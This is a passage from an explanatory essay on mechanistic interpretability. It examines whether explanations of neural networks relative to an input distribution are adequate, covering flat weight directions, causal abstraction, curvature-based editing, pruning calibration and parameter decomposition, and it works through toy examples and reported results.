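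The accuracies in these proofs are averages too. Gross and colleagues used a uniform D, in which all sequences are equally likely, although their method also works for other distributions. A proved accuracy of 95.31 per cent allows errors on nearly 800,000 sequences, without showing which ones. If another distribution makes some sequences more common, but none more than *r* times as common as before, the error rate is at most *r* times 4.69 per cent. This bound guarantees nothing once *r* reaches 22, and an adversary who always chooses the same sequence makes it 16.8 million times as common.

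The uniform D also hides a weakness in the explanation. The claim that the models copy the number they attend to is reliable only for numbers above about 6. For smaller ones, attending to a number can raise another number's score more than its own. Sequences in which all four numbers are that small make up about 0.01 per cent of D, so the flaw barely affects the average. It would matter a great deal to someone who used the model only on small numbers, even though D includes all of those sequences.

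Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a result about circuits that doesn't rely on averaging over inputs. They studied image-processing networks, whose inputs vary continuously, and defined a small region around each sampled image. They joined the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then used a verification program to check whether the two outputs stayed within a set tolerance of each other everywhere in those regions.

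Hadad and colleagues found some circuits by checking only sampled images, and between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of these passed verification, depending on the dataset. When they used the verifier during the search, all the resulting circuits passed and were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, these circuits had about 19 components on average instead of 16. But each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

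These guarantees apply to every point in a region, however unlikely, but not to anything outside the regions. The low pass rates also suggest that a circuit described as "faithful on D" because it matches the network on a finite sample may fail on inputs almost identical to those in the sample.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a simple algorithm correctly summarises the causes and effects inside a network. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the subtotal in a particular place, and then adds the third. Given 1, 3 and 5, it would store 4 and output 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, it would store 9. If the hypothesis is correct, running the network on 1, 3 and 5 but replacing the activation in that place with the one from the run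 on 4, 5 and 6 should give 9 + 5 = 14.

This swap should change the answer to the one the algorithm predicts. It resembles the opposite test that a commenter proposed to Redwood. It can also reveal problems that ordinary testing would miss, since the blog post notes that a network can get every answer right and still fail some of the swaps.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an exact form of causal abstraction, in which the algorithm must match the network for every input and every intervention. This definition involves no probabilities, but it allows no partial matches, and trained networks seldom match a simple algorithm perfectly. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper therefore adds a graded version, which requires a measure of error, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean.

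One of their examples is an algorithm that can add only multiples of 10, so it first rounds each number down. For 17 + 25 it gives 30, but the true sum rounded down is 40. The algorithm is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. If all last digits are equally common, this happens 45 times in 100, for an average error of 4.5. If every input ended in a digit from 0 to 4, the average error would be zero. Geiger and colleagues also mention using the largest error instead of the average, which is 10 here. This still requires a range of interventions, but it doesn't matter how common each one is.

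Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the largest set of inputs on which a hypothesis is exactly right. They studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They sampled 1,000 pairs of sentences that the network judged correctly and swapped activations between every two of these examples, about a million tests in all. They linked two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted answers. The score was the share of the 1,000 examples in the largest group where every example was linked to every other and at least one swap changed the answer.

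For almost all the intermediate steps they tested, the researchers found a sizeable group of sentences in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The groups were much smaller in an older type of network. The researchers are unusually frank that their account of the network is valid only on such groups, a limit that doesn't involve probabilities. But they find each group by running the test, and the score doesn't provide a rule for deciding whether a new sentence belongs to it.

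*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that even when a network matches an algorithm exactly, the map from the network's states to the algorithm's states may be so entangled that it gives little insight into the network's behaviour.

### Ranges and difference-makers

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation should show how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. The generalisation behind it must hold under some range of interventions, but not necessarily all of them. For example, the rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it fails once the weight is heavy enough to deform the spring, but it still explains the length of a spring with a modest weight on it.

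This supports the idea that explanations can be limited to a range of inputs, but it gives much less support to the other parts of premise 1. The rule about springs doesn't depend on how often people use each weight, and its range includes weights that nobody has hung on the spring. Woodward also holds that a generalisation with a wider range gives a deeper explanation. On this view, an explanation on D is a real explanation, but one that also works outside D is better.

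Premise 3, that an explanation may omit what makes no difference, is close to the view Michael Strevens defends in *Depth* (2008). His method starts with a full description of the causes of an event and removes every detail that isn't needed to guarantee the event. If a ball breaks a window, the explanation omits the ball's colour and replaces its exact weight with the fact that it was heavy enough.

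Whether a property makes a difference depends on the alternatives considered. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying the bird pecks at a target because the target is crimson would be misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. But if every red object in the bird's cage were crimson, its behavior there could not show that it responds to red in general.

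Premise 3 has another difficulty that remains even when an explanation covers every possible input. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a circuit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six parts. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are on.

- Part 1 copies the second input.
- Parts 2 and 3 both copy the first input.
- Parts 4 and 5 are on when the two inputs differ.
- Part 6 is always off.

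Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals the second input. Part 1 alone would give the same output in all four cases, and so would parts 2 and 4 together, although these two small circuits share no parts. Removing only part 1 from the original would change the output, even though removing parts 1, 3, 5 and 6 together would not.

So "makes no difference" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which other parts stay in place. Premise 3 is still reasonable, but it needs a rule for removing several parts at once. Without one, two researchers could both follow the premise correctly and describe entirely different mechanisms.

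### The unbroken glass

Premise 1 assumes that we are explaining a behaviour, but its opponents can say that we should explain the network itself. A wine glass that has always been kept in a padded box is still fragile because of the structure of its material. Similarly, a network's weights already determine what it would do with an input that nobody has tried. Explaining the network only on the inputs tried so far would be like leaving fragility out of a description of the glass because it has never fallen.

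Early in training, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied answered the training pairs correctly by memorising them, and did badly on other pairs. Meanwhile, the mechanism that adds numbers as angles gradually formed. Test accuracy jumped only later, as training removed the memorising parts. For a while, the network contained a good mechanism for adding unseen pairs, although its answers to those pairs were mostly wrong. Nanda and colleagues could follow the mechanism's growth by removing the frequencies it didn't use and measuring the loss, but the network's answers alone would have given little sign of it.

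Defenders of premise 1 can reply that dispositions also depend on conditions. Calling a glass fragile means that it breaks easily under ordinary knocks, and a steel bolt isn't fragile just because a strong enough press could crush it. Similarly, nearly every network will fail on some input, so a description of its dispositions is informative only if it says which inputs trigger them. This reply is persuasive, but it shows only that an explanation needs a range of inputs, including some that have never occurred, and not that it needs a sample of inputs or their probabilities.

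Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a position between these views. They hold that researchers want to explain how a network generalises to data it hasn't seen, so they call an explanation faithful only to the extent that its steps match the network's activations at each layer. They argue that an explanation of the outputs alone must either leave out large parts of the input space or describe them too coarsely, and is unlikely to be good enough for unfamiliar inputs.

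Yet their definition of faithfulness also refers to "some data distribution D". If D contains only the inputs 0, 2, 5 and 7, the explanations "odd" and "greater than 3" could match the activations equally well. Looking inside the network rules out explanations that reach the right outputs by the wrong steps, but it doesn't remove the dependence on D.

They do offer a reason to trust such explanations, adapted from an argument about scientific theories. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and how they respond to interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were badly wrong about the mechanism. This argument is good for mechanisms that are active on D, but much weaker for those that are inactive there, like the anti-lock brakes in summer, because none of the successful predictions depended on the inactive ones.

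### What each side must concede

Supporters of premise 1 cannot claim that every mechanistic explanation depends on an input distribution, because the identity about value and output matrices holds for all inputs, as do some facts about what very small networks have learned. They also have to defend the use of averages and samples on practical grounds, because the philosophical argument only supports limiting an explanation to a range of inputs. That argument also gives no reason to prefer the range covered by a convenient dataset.

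People who think a mechanistic explanation need not depend on an input distribution have to concede that nobody has a readable explanation of everything a large network could do. Any readable account of such a network leaves something out, so whoever writes it has to decide which inputs matter.

These concessions don't affect the legitimacy claim, which is only about explanations that someone has chosen to make relative to D. But some explanations don't depend on a distribution, at least for small networks and modest claims, so the sufficiency claim can't be defended by saying that it is pointless to ask for them. Anyone who says that distribution-relative explanations are enough has to show that they are enough for a particular use.

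## When a flat weight direction makes no difference

Explaining a network relative to D still requires deciding which weight directions to leave out. Under Premise 2, we can leave out directions that are flat on D because they make no difference to the network's behaviour there. Whether Premise 2 is true depends on which loss is flat, how flat it is, and how far the weights move.

### Comparing outputs instead of scores

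The behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues compares an altered network with the original. If *w*₀ stands for the original weights and *w* for the altered ones, then

L(*w*) = average over *x* in D of ‖*f*(*x*, *w*) − *f*(*x*, *w*₀)‖²

where *f*(*x*, *w*) is the network's output on input *x*, and the double bars with the square mean "square the difference in each output and add them up". Correct answers play no part in this. The loss is zero at *w*₀ and can't be negative, so the original weights always lie at the bottom of the surface, even if training stopped early. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their choice of squared differences as arbitrary. For a language model they suggest KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

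A toy network shows why the ordinary task loss is unsuitable. The network takes two numbers and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Under D, the input is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), with equal probability. With both weights at 0.5, the outputs are 1 and −1. Suppose the correct answers are 2 and 0, and the task loss is the average absolute error. Each output is off by 1, so the task loss is 1.

If both weights rise to 0.75, the outputs become 1.5 and −1.5. The errors are now 0.5 and 1.5, which still average 1. The task loss is flat all the way from the old weights to the new ones, but both outputs have changed, and the behavioural loss has risen from 0 to 0.25. So premise 2 is false if "flat" refers to the task loss.

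### Two weights and a rare input

Every input in D consists of two equal numbers, so this toy network's output on D depends only on the sum of its weights. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (100.5, −99.5) both sum to 1, so they give identical outputs on D. The behavioural loss between them is exactly zero, and premise 2 is true without qualification. But on the input (1, 0), the first pair gives 0.5 and the second gives 100.5.

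Now suppose D does produce (1, 0), but only once in a million inputs. The outputs on that input differ by 100, so the squared difference is 10,000. This adds only 0.01 to the behavioural loss, because it is weighted by the input's probability of one in a million.

Researchers usually find such directions with the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along its eigenvector around a given point. If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss is flat in that direction, at least for very small steps.

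In the toy network, raising both weights by *t* gives a behavioural loss of 4*t*², while raising one by *t* and lowering the other by *t* gives a loss of only 0.000001*t*². Moving the weights 100 each in opposite directions therefore gives the same loss as moving them 0.05 each in the same direction. Most experiments would not detect even the small loss in the second direction, because a random sample of 10,000 inputs has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing (1, 0). Without that input, the measured curvature of the second direction is exactly zero.

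A small behavioural loss still allows large changes in output on rare inputs. If the loss is below ε, the squared change in output on an input with probability *p* is at most ε ÷ *p*. With ε = 0.01, the output can change by at most about 0.32 on an input that makes up a tenth of D, but by up to 100 on a one-in-a-million input. For nearly flat directions, then, premise 2 has to become the weaker claim that they make little difference on average.

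Bushnaq and colleagues still have a good reason to use a threshold. Training never finishes perfectly, so a real network is an algorithm plus some noise that nobody needs to explain. They regard the choice of threshold as an open problem and suggest that it should depend on the question. Someone who trains several copies of a network from different random starting points might set the threshold at about the size of the differences between the copies. This would suit a study of what training reliably produces, but not finding out what one particular network does with (1, 0).

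The threshold also affects how many weights the network seems to have. Bushnaq and colleagues define an effective parameter count, based on how quickly the volume of acceptable weight settings grows as the threshold rises. If neither weight in the toy network may move by more than 100, the count is two at thresholds well below 0.01, where the rare input restricts the weights, and one at somewhat higher thresholds, where it no longer does.

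### Equal on the data, different inside

The weight pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) also each add up to 1. With the first pair, the network uses only the first number, and with the second, only the second number. Behavioural loss is exactly zero along the straight line between the two pairs, so a flat direction can connect two different mechanisms.

An explanation that leaves out this direction can say that the weights add up to 1, which accounts for every output on D, but not which number the network uses. A critic could reasonably say that a mechanistic explanation should reveal exactly this. The defender would reply that which number the network uses affects the output only when the two numbers differ, which never happens on D. I think that is enough for the legitimacy claim, provided that the explanation says nothing about the direction it leaves out. If the network's weights are (1, 0), someone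 who sets them to (0.5, 0.5) for convenience and then reports that the network averages its inputs has made a false claim about it.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied the same problem in networks that classify photographs. They added a small box to each picture, and the box's position indicated the correct class. A network can learn either to recognise the object or to find the box. Lubana and colleagues count two networks as using similar mechanisms if both are unaffected by the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the picture behind it.

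They trained one network on pictures with boxes and another on pictures without. Loss did not stay low along the straight line between the two sets of weights, but it did along a simple curve. With enough weights, a low-loss path always exists, however different the mechanisms are. They also point out that in linear networks a straight low-loss path can join different mechanisms, as in the toy example.

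Another of their experiments shows how little we may learn from a score on D. They took networks trained on data in which 60 per cent of the pictures had boxes, and trained them further on 2,500 pictures without boxes. They compared ordinary training with a method designed to change the network's mechanism.

| Test pictures | Ordinary further training | Method designed to change the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
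| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Informative box, but a random picture behind it | 83.4% | 8.75% |

If D contains only pictures without boxes, the two networks look almost equally accurate. The other rows show that the first still relies on the box and the second doesn't. This evidence concerns accuracy, and two networks with similar accuracy may still answer individual pictures differently. It is therefore a reason to be cautious about flat task loss, but it doesn't refute premise 2 when the behavioural loss is exactly flat.

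### Where flat directions come from

The effect of a small change to a weight on an input is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies times the sensitivity of the final output to whatever the weight feeds into. If either factor is zero on every input in D, a small change to the weight has no effect on those inputs. The same holds for combinations of weights, which leads to the first two of the three sources of flatness that Bushnaq and colleagues identify.

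**Dependent activations.** Some combination of a layer's activations is zero throughout D, as *x*₁ − *x*₂ is in the toy network. Each such combination creates one free direction for every neuron in the next layer. The toy network has one output and so one free direction, but a layer that feeds 60 neurons would have 60. Exact zeros are rare in real networks, where the combination usually varies a little. If (1, 0) turns up once in a million inputs, the root mean square of *x*₁ − *x*₂ is 0.001.

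With **dependent gradients**, the later layers don't respond to some combination of the signals they receive. Suppose a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, and its input is never positive on D. Any weight that affects the output only through this neuron can change without changing the output on D, as long as the change doesn't switch the neuron on. This case is the closest match to the example of anti-lock brakes in summer.

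**Neurons that fire together.** Suppose two neurons receive the signals *a* and *b*. Each outputs its signal if positive and zero otherwise, and the next layer adds the outputs. If *a* and *b* are always positive on the same inputs in D, a single neuron that receives *a* + *b* gives the same sum on D. But on an input outside D with *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, the two neurons give 2 + 0 = 2, and the single neuron gives 1. Attention heads that always attend to the same positions allow similar substitutions.

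Other flat directions don't depend on D, such as those that rescale successive weights or change an attention head's value and output matrices while keeping their product the same. In the small transformer that *The Local Interaction Basis* used for modular addition, each head has width 32, so changing its value and output matrices in this way gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 directions that are flat for all inputs.

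Researchers can often identify these symmetries from the network's design alone. Measuring curvature on D won't distinguish them from directions that are flat because of the data, since both have an eigenvalue of zero. Adding new inputs to D can, but only if moving the weights along the data-flat direction changes the network's output on those inputs. In the toy network, adding (2, 2) would leave the direction as flat as before, while adding (1, 0) would show that its flatness came from the data.

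### Flat nearby, steep further away

The Hessian describes the surface only close to one point, but people who leave parts out of an explanation often make large changes, such as setting whole groups of weights to zero. This difference doesn't matter in the toy network, because the flat direction stays flat however far the weights move. In other networks, a direction that is flat near the point may not stay flat farther away.

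Suppose a network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and both weights are zero. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the behavioural loss is *w*₁²*w*₂², a surface that Bushnaq and colleagues use as an example. Changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, because the other weight keeps the output at zero. But changing both to 1 gives a loss of 1, and changing both to 10 gives a loss of 10,000. Every entry in the Hessian is zero at the starting point, so this increase can't be detected from the Hessian there.

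The set of weights with zero loss is a cross rather than a whole plane. The network has two flat directions, but moving along one stops the other from being flat. Its effective parameter count is therefore one, although counting the flat directions would suggest zero.

Premise 2 applies here to each direction separately but not to both together. The circuit of Hadad and colleagues, whose parts cancelled in pairs, raised the same difficulty about removing several parts at once. The remedy is to measure the behavioural loss after the whole change, rather than add up the losses from small or separate changes. This takes more computation, but it tests what the explanation actually leaves out.

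### The weight-decay reply

On unfamiliar inputs, Bushnaq and colleagues reply that weight decay shrinks the weights that do nothing on the training data. This reply works well in the toy network. Weight decay usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is about 20,000 for (100.5, −99.5) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). Training on D keeps the sum of the weights near 1 but has no effect on the difference between them. If weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1 per cent at every step, a difference of 200 falls below 0.01 after 10,000 steps. The weights end up very close to (0.5, 0.5), and the output on (1, 0) falls from 100.5 to about 0.5.

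This also gives an analyst some basis for predictions outside D. The input (1, 0) is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which resembles the training data, and (0.5, −0.5), which doesn't. After weight decay, only the first part affects the network's output. The output is therefore moderate and predictable, but it may be wrong, as it would be if the right answer were always the first number.

The reply fails when a few training examples depend on the direction. Suppose (1, 0) appears once in a million training inputs, its correct answer is 100.5, and training minimises the average squared error plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights. If the constant is 0.0001, the penalty outweighs the error on the rare example and the network answers about 1, but if the constant is 0.0000001, the network answers about 84. A direction can therefore look almost flat on average even though the network has learned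 a large response to a rare input along it.

It also fails when D is narrower than the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues define behavioural loss on the whole training dataset, but researchers find many circuits using a few hundred sentences that follow a single pattern. Most of what the network has learned goes unused on those sentences, but weight decay won't have removed it because the network needed it for the rest of the training data.

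Neurons that fire together create a different problem, because weight decay selects one response to the unfamiliar input without making that response small. In the earlier example, with weights of 1, the squared weights add up to 4 for the two separate neurons and 3 for the single neuron that replaces them, so weight decay favours the single neuron. Both versions respond to the unfamiliar input, but they respond differently.

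### Making a network easier to read

If flat directions are clutter, removing them should make a network easier to understand. *The Local Interaction Basis* tested this by describing each layer's activations in terms of new directions, chosen in two steps. The first step finds the principal components of the activations on D, the directions along which they vary, and drops those with almost no variation. The second step works backwards from the output, measures how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer, and drops those with almost no effect.

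These steps correspond to the first two sources of flatness. The researchers then removed as many connections between the new directions as they could without harming the network's performance. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary principal components, which are computed without regard to what later layers use.

- In five small transformers trained on modular addition, the method always needed fewer connections across the attention layer. Across the layer after that, it needed fewer in three networks and more in two. In the middle of the networks, the researchers counted 3 directions that seemed to have no later effect, compared with 14 among the principal components.
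- In five simple image classifiers, the method needed fewer connections between every pair of layers. About 25 per pair were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original in one network. A single direction in each layer did nearly all the work of separating animals from vehicles.
- In Tinystories-1M, a language model with a million weights that was trained on children's stories, the connections were slightly sparser than with principal components.
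- In GPT2-small, which has 85 million, any advantage was small and inconsistent. Both methods could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections for a loss increase of less than 0.1. The researchers could interpret the first four directions, which tracked a token's position in the text, but made little sense of most of the others they examined.

Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where most of the team worked, summarised the results on language models as mostly negative. The researchers suspect the method failed because it allows no more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. If language models store features in superposition, removing unused directions doesn't separate the features that share the remaining ones. Later work on parameter decomposition drops the limit on the number of features.

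Flat directions make small networks harder to interpret, and removing them helps. In GPT2-small, the main obstacle seems to lie in the directions the model uses, so ignoring the others doesn't help an analyst much.

### What nearly flat directions contain

Experiments on larger models show what can be lost when the threshold is loose. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) removed low-curvature directions from OLMo-2 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights and public training data.

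The full Hessian of such a model is far too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it for each weight matrix from about 20 million tokens of text, using the activations that enter the matrix and the gradients that come back to it. They took the gradients from the model's own predictions instead of the correct next tokens, so the curvature measures how quickly the outputs change. Behavioural loss also measures change in the outputs, but it uses squared differences where the curvature uses KL divergence. They edited three of the model's layers, keeping the directions that made up 60 per cent of the total curvature in the chosen matrices and removing the rest.

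| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It mostly retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the rarest kind of fact tested, the names of company chief executives, was 78 per cent lower than the original's.

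Averaging explains much of this pattern. Each memorised passage depends sharply on certain weight directions, but different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on one input in 10,000 and none on the others, so its average curvature is 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every input has an average of 1, which makes it look a hundred times more important. A direction can therefore be nearly flat on average either because it is useless or because it is very useful on only a few inputs.

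The removed directions were not flat by a strict standard. On a separate collection of text, the edit raised the model's average loss by about 0.18 nats, compared with 0.01 nats for the pruning of the tiny language model described earlier. The experiment is therefore evidence against a loose threshold for flatness, but not against premise 2 when directions are exactly flat. Low curvature also may not be special, since another edit, which removed the weakest components of the weight matrices without using curvature, suppressed recitation almost as well. Merullo and colleagues caution that the low-curvature directions might contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms as well as memorised material.

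Their experiments on image classifiers test the weight-decay reply. They gave a tenth of the training pictures random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. With a standard amount of weight decay, the network still reproduced 81.6 per cent of the random labels. Removing low-curvature directions from two layers cut this to 3.5 per cent and raised accuracy on new pictures from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Weight decay had left the memorised labels in place, as the toy calculation would lead one to expect for labels the network is trained to fit, though in this case losing them was an improvement.

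Pruning offers a more direct test of how much the choice of D matters. It shrinks a model by deleting the weights that seem least important, and many methods estimate importance from a small set of texts, called calibration data. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a method called SparseGPT to delete 60 per cent of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion. SparseGPT uses the calibration data to approximate a Hessian for each layer. They repeated the pruning with different calibration data, always using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. The table shows the pruned models' scores as percentages of the original model's.

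| Calibration data | General | Common sense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Maths problems (MetaMath) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

The weights that the model needed for programming looked dispensable when judged on web text, and removing them eliminated almost all of its programming ability. A researcher who tested only common sense would hardly have noticed, because average accuracy there differed by less than 3 percentage points across the calibration sets compared. Xu and colleagues tried 15 single sources of calibration data, and none preserved every ability.

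Deleting 60 per cent of the weights is drastic, and even the general abilities that calibrating on web text should protect fell by about two-fifths. The choice of calibration data mattered much less for lighter pruning. With 30 per cent of the weights deleted, the model kept 93 per cent of its overall performance using web text and 98 per cent using the mixture, compared with 40 and 59 per cent when 60 per cent were deleted. This is what one would expect if some weights make little difference on almost any text, and heavier pruning also has to remove weights that make little difference only on the calibration data.

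Sensitivity to the calibration data also depends on the pruning method. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that SliceGPT, which removes the weaker principal components of the activations, was highly sensitive to the calibration data, while ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, was much more stable. Of the two, SliceGPT is closer to leaving out flat directions. *NIRVANA* (2025) found that adding calibration examples did not necessarily improve pruning. More web text gives a better estimate of which weights matter for web text, but it may contain very little of the programming that the model would lose.

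## Explaining the weights in use without discarding the rest

LLaMA-3.1-8B lost its programming ability when pruned on web text because the deleted weights were missing for every input, including those that needed them. Parameter decomposition can avoid this by keeping all of a network's weights, splitting them into parts that must add up to the actual weights, and identifying which parts the network needs for each input. The explanation of any one input then includes only a few parts.

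Parameter decomposition falls between explaining every weight and explaining only the weights that matter on average over D. It treats flatness as varying from input to input, so a direction that looks negligible on average can still be a necessary part of the network for a few inputs.

### Three versions of the method

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may lie in several layers, but together they form a single vector in the space of all the network's weights. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, while setting the weights to zero along the vector should not affect the output on other inputs.

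The method searches for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible in use on each input. It uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output, keeps the parts with the largest effects, and trains them to reproduce the output by themselves. This recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But every part took as much memory as the whole network, the results were sensitive to the settings, and gradients can poorly predict the effect of removing a part.

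*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to much smaller parts and replaced the gradient estimates with a direct test. It shrank the supposedly unneeded parts by random amounts and trained the resulting network to match the original's output. This version handled harder toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a search for the most damaging way to shrink the unneeded parts. It used this version, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to decompose a small language model.

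### How VPD works

1. **Split each weight matrix into subcomponents.** A subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the output. For example, a subcomponent that reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 2) turns the activations (3, 5) into (0, 6). It reads the 3, ignores the 5, and writes 3 times (0, 2). A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so that the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

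2. **Put whatever is left in a remainder.** The remainder, or delta component, is the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents. Adding it back always gives exactly the original weights. It can be far more complicated than a subcomponent, so VPD penalises its size and always treats it as unimportant.

3. **Predict what each input needs.** A second neural network gives every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at every token position. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means that it has to stay. A penalty on the total keeps these values as low as possible.

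4. **Shrink the unimportant parts.** VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. If its importance is 1, it stays as it is. If its importance is 0.3, the multiplier can be anything from 0.3 to 1, and if it is 0, the subcomponent can stay, shrink or vanish. The remainder can always vanish. Whatever the combination, the model's output should stay close to the original's.

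5. **Search for the worst combination.** Nobody can try every combination, so VPD tries random ones and also uses gradients to look for the combination that changes the output most. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their predicted importances to withstand it.

Another penalty discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. The penalty for one subcomponent used half of the time is slightly larger than the total penalty for two that are each used a quarter of the time, which favors splitting the jobs between subcomponents.

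The network that predicts importance has more than 500 million weights, going by its stated dimensions. That is about eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The predicting network also learns from inputs in D, so its predictions for an unfamiliar input need to be checked by removing the supposedly unimportant parts and seeing what happens.

### One invented part for every input

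Unimportant parts need to be removable in any combination because a decomposition can pass an easier test and still explain nothing. The easier test checks only that the important parts reproduce the output when all the others are removed. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that would pass it perfectly. For every input in the training data, it has a separate part made up to give the right output on that input. It also has one more part, which no input needs, to make the total equal the original weights.

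A network that outputs 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ has the weights (3, 1). Suppose D contains only three inputs, and someone invents a part for each:

| Input | Network's output | Invented part | Output of that part alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | (0, 4) | 4 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| (2, 1) | 7 | (0, 7) | 7 |

These parts add up to (5, 11), so a fourth part of (−2, −10) brings the total back to the real weights, (3, 1). Every input now has a one-part explanation that gives exactly the right output. But the first three parts are a lookup table that anyone could have made from a list of inputs and outputs, without examining the network's weights. On the new input (3, 1), the network outputs 10, while those parts give 4, 15 and 7, and nothing indicates which of them to use.

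The removal test exposes the invention without any new input. On (1, 1), only the part (0, 4) is supposed to matter, so leaving (5, 0) in place as well should make no difference, but the output rises from 4 to 9. If the three unneeded parts can each shrink by any amount, the output on (1, 1) can be anything from −8 to 16. The correct decomposition of this network is a single part, (3, 1), which is needed on all three inputs.

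The invented parts match every output on D but are wrong about how the network produces those outputs, so matching outputs on D is not enough to explain the network. Even if we consider only inputs from D, the claim that distribution-relative explanations suffice must therefore be limited to explanations that pass a stricter test than matching outputs.

The legitimacy claim still holds, because no direction is flat on all three of these inputs. The part (0, 4) differs from the true weights by (3, −3), which doesn't affect the output on (1, 1) but changes it by 3 on (1, 2). The lookup table relies on explaining inputs one at a time. Each explanation then has its own D containing a single input, which leaves many more directions flat.

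Braun and colleagues had already described a similar case, in which specialist networks replace the invented parts and a last part cancels them out. That exact case could not occur in a real decomposition, which has far fewer parts than inputs. A milder version is feature splitting, in which a method divides one general mechanism into more and more specialised pieces. Braun and colleagues point out that a method which only has to reproduce a layer's outputs can keep adding such pieces, even if the layer performs one simple linear operation. Requiring the pieces to add up to the real weights, and not to affect the output when they are supposed to be inactive, removes much of this freedom.

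The stricter test also lets people combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts explains how a model closes brackets and another explains how it chooses pronouns. If each set still works when the other is present, the two together explain both behaviours. The lookup table's parts for (1, 1) and (1, 2) can't be combined this way, because together they give 9 and 13 instead of 4 and 5.

### Results on a small language model

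Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with about 67 million weights on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed only the roughly 28 million weights outside the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. They allotted 38,912 subcomponents to the 24 matrices, and about 10,000 remained "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, the model needed 205 subcomponents, or 2.1 per cent of those alive.

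The table shows how well the model predicts text with different combinations of subcomponents. Every row except the first leaves out the remainder. The last column shows what percentage of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Validation loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
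| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that the remainder does little on ordinary text, which is good evidence that it is flat there. This is better evidence than low curvature, because the researchers removed the whole remainder instead of changing it slightly. But the short explanations contain only the important subcomponents, and with these alone the loss is at least 2.94. These explanations omit much of what the model learned in the last seven-eighths of its training.

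The search for damaging combinations gives a less favourable result. It ran on a batch of 128 passages, and the researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original's, using KL divergence:

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

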